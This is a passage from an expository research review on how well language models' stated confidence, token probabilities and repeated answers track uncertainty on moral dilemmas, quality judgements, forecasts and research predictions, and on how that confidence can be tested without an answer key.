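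These figures show overconfidence only if a model's confidence should match the share of people who agree. A person with settled moral views would also score badly by that standard. A human-like spread also shows little by itself. Llama 2 7B was about as undecided as people were, but it agreed with them on only six of the 20 scenarios, so it was often undecided on the wrong ones.

Decisive answers could still change when the researchers added morally relevant detail, such as the harm an action would prevent, the victim's suffering or a family tie. These additions typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were decisive in the original scenarios but often reversed their answers after the additions. In a case about banning a controversial user from a platform, spelling out the consequences moved some models from never breaking the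 rule to always breaking it. Such a reversal may be reasonable, but 60 matching replies to one description would not show that it could happen.

### Does a settled verdict survive rewording?

A change that leaves the moral facts alone is a better test of stability. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) asked five recent models about 100 scenarios three times each. The verdict varied across repeats on zero to seven scenarios, depending on the model and whether reasoning was on. However, three of the models ran at a temperature of zero, which makes variation unlikely. Stronger evidence of stability is that each model kept its verdict on at least nine of ten reworded pairs.

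Stated confidence varied more. All five models answered that it was permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one worker instead of five, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its confidence 3 out of 5 and GPT-5.5 rated its own 5 out of 5.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models on everyday conflicts, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of the models' verdicts, which is about how often the verdicts changed without any edits. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. The explanations also became slightly more assertive after such retellings, but even for third-person retellings the difference was only about one extra confident word, or one fewer hedge, per 1,200 words.

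Disagreement among repeated answers partly predicted these reversals, but much of the fragility went undetected. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for 15 verdicts on each of 200 posts, used one as the reference, and computed the entropy of the other 14. Higher entropy was associated with more reversals when the posts were edited, with correlations ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3.

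The largest effects of wording come from models acting as agents. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine models dilemmas such as whether to stop a chemical leak without a manager's approval. They wrote each dilemma in five ways and ran each version 100 times. In the most extreme case, wording alone changed the rate of one choice by 99 percentage points. This is the maximum over many comparisons, so it doesn't contradict Madur's results on short and often famous dilemmas. But it shows that a model can choose one action in nearly every run under one wording and the opposite action in nearly every run under another.

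### When a model may decline to choose

All these studies push models towards a verdict. Perhaps models would express hesitation as often as people do if the prompts allowed it.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one available kidney and two patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. When respondents had to choose a patient, people went against the majority 17.3% of the time, averaged over 14 cases. Eight models, each asked 60 times, did so between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time. A gap is unsurprising because the human figure reflects disagreement among many people, while each model's figure reflects variation in its own answers.

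The coin-flip experiment is fairer because each person could express their own hesitation. In most cases, people chose to flip a coin at an appreciable rate, while the models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin more often than the other models but much less often than people. The researchers then replaced the coin-flip option with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". Indecision remained rare under every wording.

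After training on human decisions, four open models began to use the coin. However, more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the flips people made. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models failed to learn when indecision is appropriate. The test can't quite show that, because the model saw only the patients and had to predict one unidentified person's answer. If 30% of people would flip a coin in any given case, a model that matched this rate by flipping at random would still miss 70% of the real flips, and 70% of its own flips would come where the person had chosen a patient.

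With different answer options, models very often decline to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 24 models endorse in the abstract with those their choices favor in concrete dilemmas. They measured stated preferences by asking models to compare pairs drawn from 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They measured revealed preferences with dilemmas in which each action served different values. When models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they gave one of those neutral answers in 48.2% to 100% of the abstract comparisons.

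The researchers ranked the values in each setting and computed the rank correlation between the two rankings. It depended heavily on who could abstain from what:

| Abstract comparisons | Concrete dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher; about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
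| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Dropping the neutral answers explains both changes. In the abstract comparisons, it removes pairs on which the model had only a weak preference, and the ranking based on the remaining pairs predicts forced choices better. In the dilemmas, many models answered neutrally so often that few choices were left to rank, so a correlation near zero is weak evidence about whether the models act on their values. The study also collected only one deterministic answer per question, so we can't tell whether a forced choice that replaced "Depends" would have varied from run to run.

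The kidney and value studies ask different kinds of questions, which helps explain why their results seem to conflict. Whether truthfulness outweighs privacy depends on the case, so "Depends" is often the best answer. The kidney cases supply the facts and ask for an allocation, and a coin flip is a way of making one. Abstention rates also depend partly on the response format. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a Reddit post with no instructions, 21% of the replies reached no verdict, compared with 0.2% and 2.0% for the same dilemmas under two formats that asked for a verdict.

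### Ratings without verdicts

A model can also report its confidence without giving a verdict. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, gave that small model 31 versions of the trolley problem. Some varied how one could divert the trolley, and others varied who would die. Nineteen replies recommended intervening, one recommended doing nothing, and 11 made no definite recommendation. All 31 rated the model's confidence between 6 and 9 out of 10.

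Because the reply gave no verdict, the number might express confidence in the argument the reply had just described. This reading fits several replies, which attributed the case for intervening to "most people" and then said that the decision depends on one's values. Alternatively, the model may have produced a number by default.

All four ratings below 8 came from replies that gave no verdict, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time if ratings and verdicts were unrelated. This is only a hint of a relationship, because such a pattern is easy to find after the fact and the study had only one reply per prompt.

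On factual questions, Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, showed that stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was correct. If the same holds for moral questions, a rating of 6 may signal that the model is less willing to take a side. That would be useful to know and requires no moral answer key, but the rating isn't a probability that the model's moral view is true.

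### With correct answers and without them

If moral questions have correct answers, a confidence figure can be read as the chance that a model's answer is correct. Even without knowing the answers, we can show that the models' near-total agreement with themselves across repeated runs overstates this chance for at least some of them. With reasoning off, the five models in Madur's study disagreed with one another on 21 scenarios, mostly splitting 4 to 1 and sometimes 3 to 2. Their average accuracy on those scenarios was therefore at most about 74%, which they would reach only if the majority was always right. Yet each model gave the same verdict all three times on at least 14 of the 21.

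Someone who thinks moral questions generally have correct answers may also think that some dilemmas have none, because neither action is better. They might put 30% on "wrong", 20% on "not wrong", and 50% on there being no fact that favors either. If a prompt offers only the first two options, their probabilities have to add up to 100%, and the reader can't recover the 50% assigned to neither.

If moral questions have no correct answers, confidence could still mean several things:

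- **Strength:** how strongly someone disapproves. This differs from certainty even in ordinary speech, because one can be sure that a broken promise is a minor wrong and unsure whether eating meat is a grave one.
- **Stability:** how likely someone is to keep the view after hearing objections. For a model, researchers can test this by adding the objections and sampling again.
- **Fit with someone's values:** how likely it is that the action conflicts with what a particular person cares about. A user could confirm or reject such a prediction after thinking it over.

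If a request for confidence doesn't specify which of these it means, the model has to pick one, as with any contested question. Both views also allow for factual uncertainty. For example, whether a patient will survive a transplant has an answer regardless of the nature of ethics, and a model could state that probability separately from its moral verdict.

### Uncertainty, indifference and conflict

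A respondent may be evenly balanced between two actions for different reasons. They may be uncertain, because they lack a fact or don't know which moral view is right. They may be indifferent, because nothing they care about is at stake. Or they may be in conflict, because they hold strong values that favor opposite actions.

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) formalize indifference and conflict for people helping to design a decision rule. In their model, a person has several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible and protecting family. Someone choosing whether to spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag is indifferent because the choice engages none of their priorities. Choosing between one's mother and 1,000 strangers creates conflict because two strong priorities favor different options.

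Forced choices erase the difference. The standard statistical model of such choices, called Bradley–Terry, gives each option a single score:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If one priority adds 10 points to A and another adds 10 to B, the scores are equal and $P(A)$ is 0.5. $P(A)$ is also 0.5 if neither priority adds anything, so it doesn't distinguish conflict from indifference. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that letting people report conflict or indifference could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

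A language model's 50–50 split is equally ambiguous, whether it comes from token probabilities, repeated answers or a stated number. Telling the cases apart requires a further change to the question:

| Why the choice is balanced | Example | What should tip it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Nobody has said whether the stranger is in danger | Supplying the fact |
| Moral uncertainty | Two moral theories disagree and both seem plausible | A good argument for one of them |
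| Indifference | Two promises of equal and trivial importance | Any small advantage on one side |
| Conflict | Saving one's mother or 1,000 strangers | A large change in what is at stake, but not a small one |

The contrast between the last two rows is a familiar test in philosophy. One more stranger would not settle the choice for anyone torn between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers. Researchers could test a model this way by adding a slight advantage to one option and measuring how far the token probability or the share of answers moves. A system that worked like the Bradley–Terry formula would fail because adding 0.1 points to A raises $P(A)$ from 0.50 to 0.52 in both cases, so it would not distinguish a tragic choice from a tie.

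Some models may rarely treat a choice as balanced, because they rank one consideration above the rest. In a second kidney experiment by Dickerson and colleagues, two DeepSeek models always favored the younger patient, regardless of drinking habits or history of cancer. People usually favored the younger patient too, but would pick an older patient over a young heavy drinker who had had cancer. A strict ranking of values never produces a conflict, which would help explain why models so rarely chose to flip the coin.

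Token probability is the least helpful of the three measures for moral dilemmas because it comes with no reasons. It can measure precisely how a slight advantage for one option affects the answer, but only when the model answers without reasoning first. Sampled answers include reasons, which may show whether the runs disagree about a fact or about how to weigh two values. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a written reason may not be what produced the verdict.

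A stated confidence of 50% can't distinguish the cases either, but a prompt can if it offers "these matter equally", "these values conflict" and "I need more information" as separate answers. Models may not use these labels accurately, however. Among the models that Mahajan and colleagues tested, Gemma 3 4B chose "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time and Qwen3 8B mostly chose "Depends", which may reflect a bias toward one label more than a difference in values. The small-advantage test can check this, because slightly improving one option should change a model's choice if it called the options equal, but not if it reported a conflict.

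## Judgements of quality, forecasts and predictions of research results

Nobody can look up whether a summary is good, whether a central bank will cut interest rates next spring, or whether an untried experiment will work. But researchers have more to check a model's confidence against on these questions than on a moral dilemma, because experts can rate the summary, and the bank's decision and the experiment's result will eventually be known.

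### Models as judges of text

Companies and researchers often use language models to grade text because human graders are slow and expensive. Many texts get the same grade, so a finer score is useful. G-Eval, a widely used method, asks the model for a rating from 1 to 5 and averages the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. If the model gives probabilities of 0.2 to 3, 0.7 to 4 and 0.1 to 5, the score is 3.9, which separates this text from others that would also get a 4. The alternative is to ask the model whether the text meets a standard and how confident it is in its answer.

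Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argues that the usual advice to use token probabilities no longer suits the newest models. The main test used news summaries that experts had rated for consistency with the article, coherence and relevance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the experts' agreement was 0.80 for consistency, 0.55 for coherence and 0.40 for relevance. Hsiao measured how well each model's scores matched the experts' ranking of the summaries, and how steeply that match declined as the experts agreed less.

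G-Eval's token-weighted scores matched the experts' ratings more closely than stated confidence did for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but stated confidence was the closer match for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Stated confidence matched the ratings more closely with each new GPT model, while G-Eval's results went up and down.

This comparison covers only four models, because Anthropic's models and the newest Gemini models don't provide token probabilities. The prompts also differed, as well as the confidence measure. G-Eval asked for a rating, while the other prompts asked for a true-or-false verdict, and the fullest of them had the model argue both sides first, so some of the advantage may come from the extra reasoning. A shallow decline also doesn't establish a good match, since random scores would show no decline at all.

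Hsiao's larger test, with 16 models, compared only two ways of asking for stated confidence. With the fuller prompt, the correlation between the models' scores and people's ratings fell less steeply as expert agreement fell, by 0.143 per unit of agreement. This made the drop from consistency to relevance about 0.06 smaller. On a separate set of chatbot replies, where Hsiao measured disagreement for each reply, the fuller prompt reduced the slope only from 0.280 to 0.258. The models' scores still matched people's ratings much less well where people disagreed.

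The fuller prompt included a warning that the model had "been consistently overconfident in past evaluations". When models checked claims against source documents, adding this warning to the basic prompt cut GPT-4.1's calibration error from 0.112 to 0.040 and left its accuracy almost unchanged. It improved calibration for all ten models tested. The warning helped because the models were overconfident, as the answer key showed. Judgements of qualities such as relevance have no answer key, so a researcher can't tell whether the warning corrects the model's confidence or just lowers it.

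*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured all three kinds of confidence on the same 350 pairs of responses. One response in each pair was correct and the other subtly wrong, so these judgements weren't contested. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE for six of the eight models with all three measures. GPT-4.1 picked the correct response 63% of the time, and its ECE was poor on all three measures: 0.264 for stated confidence, 0.349 for agreement among ten answers and 0.345 for token probability. The ECEs for agreement and token probability were within 0.05 of each other for every model, mostly because both kinds of confidence were usually close to 100%.

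A panel of different models doesn't necessarily judge better than a single model. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) point out that models with similar training can agree for the same bad reason. They tested five ways of predicting when a panel's majority vote would be wrong, using 17 judges on both MMLU's exam questions and Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot replies. The AUROCs ranged from 0.693 to 0.794 on exam questions and from 0.625 to 0.696 on user votes. Even in the half of cases that the best method rated safest, the panel was wrong on 6.2% of exam questions and disagreed with the user 19.5% of the time.

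Some of this difference comes from the labels, because each Chatbot Arena label is one user's vote. If 75% of users would prefer reply A, a panel that always picks A will still be marked wrong a quarter of the time, and an uncertainty measure can't predict which user happened to vote.

### Why unrelated measures can be equally useful

Translation poses a similar problem to open-ended grading, because a sentence can have many good translations. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) tested whether the confidence of two open models, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B, could locate the errors that human annotators had marked in the models' translations from English into five languages. The researchers read the token probabilities from the original translation, then asked the same model in separate prompts how confident it was in each word. These prompts didn't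 mention that the translation was the model's own, so the answers were closer to a reviewer's opinion than to self-assessment.

The table shows two of the seven measures tested, averaged over the languages. F1 shows how well each measure found the errors, with 1 as a perfect score.

| | Aya 23 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| F1, random guessing | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| F1, token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 |
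| F1, stated confidence per word | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Rank correlation between the two measures | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The two measures were about equally good at finding errors, or equally bad, but hardly correlated. This is less strange than it sounds. Suppose two measures $a$ and $b$ have nothing in common except that each is related to whether a word is correct, $y$. Their correlation is then the product of their correlations with correctness:

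$$\rho_{ab} = \rho_{ay}\,\rho_{by}$$

If two measures each have a correlation of 0.3 with correctness and their errors are unrelated, their correlation with each other is only 0.09. Even for two good measures, with correlations of 0.7, it is only 0.49. So we should expect weak measures to disagree about most individual words unless they share the same mistakes.

In translation, two synonyms that fit equally well may each get a token probability of 0.45, although neither is an error. Stated ratings avoid that problem, but the models flagged too many punctuation marks and too few nouns in their word ratings. Every rating was also a multiple of 0.1, and about 97% of Aya's were multiples of 0.2. Such coarse ratings create many ties, which make a high rank correlation harder to reach.

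The measures look better on calibration than on error detection, but calibration is a poor test when errors are rare. The best measure, based on the entropy of the next-token distribution, had an average ECE of 0.06 for Aya and 0.05 for Llama. The random baseline's F1 implies that roughly 4% to 6% of tokens were wrong, so complete confidence in every token would have given about the same ECE.

A low token probability and a low stated confidence are therefore different warnings for someone checking a translation, and neither can replace the other. Using both may catch more errors, as it did on the exam-style questions Del and colleagues studied.

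### Forecasts

Until the outcome of a forecast is known, one available check is whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another.

When a model forecasts an event, its answer is the stated probability. Counting how often it answers "yes" over repeated runs would not recover that probability because, as with the biased coin, a model that gives an event a 30% chance should answer "no" every time. Researchers therefore usually average the stated probabilities from several runs.

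Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, compared a single stated probability with such an average on 1,614 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. All the questions resolved after the models' training data ended. For the open models, they also had the model write a rationale and answer "Yes" or "No", and used the token probability of "Yes". These are the Brier scores, where lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25:

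| Model | One stated probability | Average of several | Token probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.143 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.151 | 0.265 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.158 | 0.143 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.185 | 0.169 | 0.222 |

Averaging helped every model. The average came from three runs for Claude and ten for the others. There is a mathematical reason to expect an improvement. If $p_m$ is the forecast from run $m$ and $\bar p$ is the average of $M$ forecasts, then

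$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - y)^2 = (\bar p - y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - \bar p)^2$$

The left side is the average score of the individual forecasts. The score of the average forecast is better by exactly the variance between runs. Qwen3 32B improved by 0.015, which would correspond to runs that typically differed from their average by about 12 percentage points. This is only an estimate because the single forecasts used a temperature of zero.

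The token probabilities scored much worse because they were far too extreme, and Llama's did worse than always saying 50%. But the token probabilities ranked the events about as well as the single stated forecasts did (AUROCs of 0.656 and 0.655 for Llama, and 0.664 and 0.661 for Qwen3 32B). Dai and colleagues attribute the extreme values to the written rationale, because the "Yes" or "No" is nearly settled once the model has written it, as with the saturated verdicts of judge models.

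The human crowd had a Brier score of 0.061, far better than any of the models. The comparison is unequal because people could follow the news and revise their forecasts while the questions were open.

Token probabilities can also be used without a yes-or-no answer. Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, look at every percentage the model might have written and weight each one, $P_i$, by its token probability $\pi_i$:

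$$\hat P = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i P_i}{\sum_i \pi_i}, \qquad \hat U = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \pi_i (P_i - \hat P)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i}}$$

If a model gives "70" a token probability of 0.6, "80" a probability of 0.3 and "60" a probability of 0.1, the forecast is 72% and its uncertainty $\hat U$ is 6 points. A single stated answer would normally be 70% and would not show the alternatives.

Their system had a Brier score of 0.186 on 72 events, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o alone. But it also searched for recent news and trends, and adjusted its probabilities using the outcomes of other forecasts. The study doesn't test these steps separately, so it's unclear how much the weighting contributed. In principle, weighting takes less compute than averaging because it needs only one run, but it misses the variation between runs. The two studies used different events, so their scores don't show which method is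 better.

Dai and colleagues asked models to give probability forecasts and to rate their confidence in each one separately. This confidence was a noisy guide to the size of the errors. The variance among repeated forecasts was more informative, although it distinguished less well between the most uncertain cases.

Their own method did best. They trained a small model to turn a stated forecast into a Beta distribution over the event's probability. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, but their standard deviations are about 0.07 and 0.20. An event happens only once, so its outcome can't show which distribution is right. The researchers therefore also trained the model on the spread of human forecasts, or of market prices over time. With Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts, this reduced the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125.

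The width of the distribution predicted errors well, but partly for mathematical reasons. Beta distributions tend to be wider when their mean is near 0.5, and a forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 even when 50% is the correct probability. The width is also partly an estimate of how much people disagree, because the training data contained that disagreement.

### Experiments nobody has run yet

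*SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, tested whether language models can help scientists guess which experiments will work before spending limited time and money on them. Its 405 questions cover experiments in physics, biology and chemistry that first appeared online after March 2025. One question asks which of several chemicals would best help the larvae of a marine worm survive freezing, and the correct answer was that they would all do equally well.

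The models, which had no web access, were right 14% to 26% of the time, compared with about 20% for human experts. The models and the experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in their answer and how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment.

The models' ratings were almost useless for judging their accuracy, which was only about 20% even when they reported very high confidence and said that the result was highly predictable. The experts' accuracy rose with their confidence, and also with feasibility, from about 5% on the questions they considered infeasible to about 80% on those they considered feasible. Feasibility is a judgement about the question rather than the expert's own answer, so a chemist may think that any competent specialist could predict a reaction and still doubt their own guess.

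The 80% accuracy can apply to only a small share of the questions. If the experts had scored 5% on all the others, an overall accuracy of 20% would mean that a fifth of the questions were in the top group. They scored higher than 5% on the middle groups, so the true share was probably smaller.

The models were more accurate on the questions that the experts had rated as feasible, so the experts' ratings were a better guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own ratings. The experiments therefore were not all equally unpredictable for the models, so this cannot explain why the models' ratings were uninformative. Giving the models relevant background facts raised their accuracy by about three percentage points on average, but their stated confidence stayed roughly the same.

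The newest models in the study date from December 2025, and later ones may be better at this. Sehwag and colleagues also measured only stated ratings, so their results don't show whether token probabilities or repeated answers would have identified the predictable experiments. The forecasting study by Dai and colleagues comes closer to comparing all three measures on open questions, but it concerns world events rather than research, and it averages stated probabilities instead of counting repeated answers.

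### Research proposals

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, asked 12 models to classify 1,099 research proposals as sound or unsound. The proposals were taken from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with the results removed. The labels came from the conference reviewers' soundness scores.

Under a standard prompt, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. When a stricter prompt told them to reject a proposal unless the idea and the design were clearly strong, they approved only 36.2% of the sound proposals and 19.9% of the unsound ones, so the average model must have changed its verdict on more than half of the proposals.

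Repeating either prompt alone would have hidden most of this variation. GPT-5.4 approved 74.6% of the sound proposals under the standard prompt but rejected all 1,099 proposals under the strict one. Repeated answers to the strict prompt would almost certainly have agreed, and anyone who saw only those answers would conclude that the model was certain.

The change doesn't necessarily show confused judgement, since the strict prompt called for more rejections. On average, the strict prompt seems to have moved the threshold without helping the models tell good proposals from bad ones. The gap between the approval rates for sound and unsound proposals was 17.8 percentage points under the standard prompt and 16.3 under the strict one. Models varied, and Claude Opus 4.6's gap grew from 25.4 to 38.6 points. If the models' confidence ranked the proposals well, a graded confidence would be more useful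 here than a verdict, because users could choose their own threshold.

The reviewers had seen the complete papers, so the labels might partly reflect results that the models couldn't see. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

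Expert labels are themselves uncertain, and making them more reliable takes extra work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with a colleague's preference between two proposals only 53% of the time, which is about chance level. Overall agreement afterward was 49%, so discussion alone didn't help. But when the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, agreement was 68%.

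Stated confidence was informative for these researchers only at the top of the scale. After discussion, agreement was 68% for preferences held with strong confidence, 42% for medium and 46% for weak. The 68% is a rough estimate because only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion met the standard for strong confidence.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence preferences in which the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs, and other researchers agreed with the preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. The filters removed most of the pairs on which researchers were unsure or nearly indifferent, so the results provide little evidence about them. Those pairs are also the most contested,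 and a good measure of confidence would be most useful there.

The models stated a probability that each proposal was the preferred one, and reversing the order of the two proposals changed these probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged the probabilities over both orders.

Even perfect confidence would look wrong against labels like these. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that the labels and the other researchers' preferences are equally accurate, with independent mistakes. If each is right with probability $a$, they agree with probability

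$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.77$$

which gives an $a$ of about 0.87. A model that always chose the better proposal with 100% confidence would then match only 87% of the labels, and would appear overconfident by 13 percentage points. The labels are probably somewhat more accurate than this, because they come from the most confident researchers, but the benchmark can't show by how much.

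## Testing confidence without an answer key

Errors in the labels can make good confidence estimates look bad, and many contested questions have no labels at all. We can check forecasts against eventual outcomes and stated distributions against polls, but neither comparison can show whether a model should be 60% confident that breaking a promise is wrong. Researchers can still test whether the 60% fits the model's other figures, holds when the question is reworded, changes in response to evidence and matches what the model does.

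### Coherence

A model's confidence in a claim and in its negation should sum to 1. A claim should also get at least as much confidence as anything that implies it. If a model gives 30% to "the bank will cut rates by half a point in March", it must give at least 30% to "the bank will cut rates in March".

In separate conversations, a model might give 60% to "breaking the promise is wrong" and 55% to "breaking the promise is not wrong". If these are the prices, $0.60 and $0.55, of bets that each pay $1 if the claim is true, someone who sells both bets collects $1.15 and pays out $1 whichever claim is true. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when a single probability distribution fits them all.

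Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the largest guaranteed profit as a measure of incoherence. If $p_i$ is the stated probability of claim $i$, $b_i$ is the size of the bet on it, and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if the claim is true in outcome $j$ and 0 if not, the measure is

$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

In the promise example, the profit is $0.15 on two $1 bets, or 7.5 cents per dollar staked. This matches the smallest adjustment that would make the figures coherent, which is to lower each by 7.5 points, to 52.5% and 47.5%. Any coherent view, including the correct one if it exists, therefore differs from at least one of the model's figures by at least 7.5 points. The test gives a minimum error without an answer key, but it doesn't show which figure is wrong.

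A model's confidence in a moral claim and its confidence in the claim's negation may reasonably add up to less than 100%, because the remainder can be the chance that there is no fact either way, but a total above 100% is much harder to justify.

Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models a stock's returns over 60 days and asked for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events the next day, each in a separate session. In one bad case, a model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other, which should have been 0.7833. The average profit from betting against such inconsistencies ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. So at least one of Mistral's 14 probabilities was typically about 20 points away from any coherent forecast.

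Repeating the questions would not have exposed the problem, because 95% of GPT-OSS's answers were identical across five runs. Irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made its forecasts less coherent. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt nearly eliminated the incoherence. Similarly, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that figures from different conversations often broke the rules of probability, but stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation. Models can apparently keep their probabilities consistent when the figures appear together, so separate conversations are the harder test. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, had already found that models broke the rules in some of the same ways as people.

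*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compares confidence measures using a set of tests called CoherenceBench. The tests include two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The researchers measured confidence on the whole question, then revealed the director's name and measured confidence on the remaining step. That step should be easier, but for 31% of the questions, a Qwen reasoning model's sampled answers agreed with each other less on it than on the whole question.

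This figure probably overstates the incoherence. First, agreement among 16 answers is a noisy estimate. If a model's true rate of giving its most common answer were 80% on both questions, the harder one would still show higher agreement in about 41% of comparisons by chance. The researchers report that many of the drops were large, though, which chance explains less well. Second, a drop can be rational. Suppose a model is 95% confident that the director is Smith and can correctly state that Smith was born in Canada. If it is then told that the director is Jones, and it has no information about Jones's birthplace, it should become less confident about where the director was born.

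Matta and colleagues also tested stated confidence and the probability a model gives the token "True" when checking its own answer. These measures violated the same rule as little as 4.9% of the time, but mainly because nearly all the figures were close to 100%. When the researchers added up a model's confidence in the different answers it had given to one question, the total differed from 100% by an average of about 500 percentage points for stated confidence and 410 for "True". Sampling agreement can't fail this test because the shares of answers always add up to 100%.

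Even a genuine pass on a coherence test is weak evidence of accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is perfectly coherent but certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

### Stability

Confidence should change when the meaning changes but not when only the wording does. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten confidence measures for both properties, using 11 models and factual questions. They reworded the instructions in ten ways. Separately, they drew ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the confidence scores within and between groups.

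The table shows the averages for three of the measures on PopQA, a question set with many obscure subjects. The two steadiness scores are 1 minus the average standard deviation, so 1 means no change. The last column shows roughly how much more the scores differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

| Measure | Steadiness across prompts | Steadiness across equivalent answers | Response to a change in meaning |
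|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

Stated confidence was the steadiest of the three, but it hardly changed with the content of the answer. The usual metrics can miss this weakness. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave every answer to a question the same confidence, based only on how hard the question was. These scores still had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01.

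The negation test checks whether the confidence scores for a claim and its opposite sum to 100%. A model that rates the case as evenly balanced should give 50% to "inheritance tax is fair" and 50% to "inheritance tax is unfair", which passes the test. A confidence measure might instead give 80% to each, which fails because the scores sum to 160%.

Xia and colleagues left out sampling agreement because their tests also rely on repeated answers. Matta and colleagues tested it by wording the same factual question in two ways. Agreement changed by 0.163 on average, compared with as little as 0.025 for the measures that were almost always near 100%. Much of the 0.163 could be noise, because with 16 answers per wording and a true rate of 80% for both, the average difference would be about 0.11 by chance alone.

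Contested questions are also harder to reword fairly. "Assisted dying" and "assisted suicide" can refer to the same act, but people who disagree about the act often disagree about whether the two phrases mean the same thing. If a model's confidence changes when one phrase replaces the other, it may be responding to a real difference in meaning. If its confidence doesn't change under any rewording, that may only show that its opinion is fixed.

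### Response to evidence

Confidence should also change according to the rules of probability. If a model gives a claim 60% and then learns something that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the odds should double from 1.5 to 3 and its confidence should rise to 75%. People who disagree about a contested question rarely agree on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true, so researchers can often test only the direction of the change.

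Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on science, trivia and maths questions, adding different kinds of text to the prompt. These are the results for GPT-4o's stated confidence on 200 science questions:

| Added text | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 0.730 |
| A correct explanation | 0.986 | 0.915 |
| A correct explanation plus sentences that contradict it | 0.977 | 0.905 |
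| The right answer, reached by luck or bad reasoning | 0.902 | 0.880 |
| An explanation altered to be false | 0.875 | 0.675 |
| An explanation that belongs to another question | 0.861 | 0.700 |

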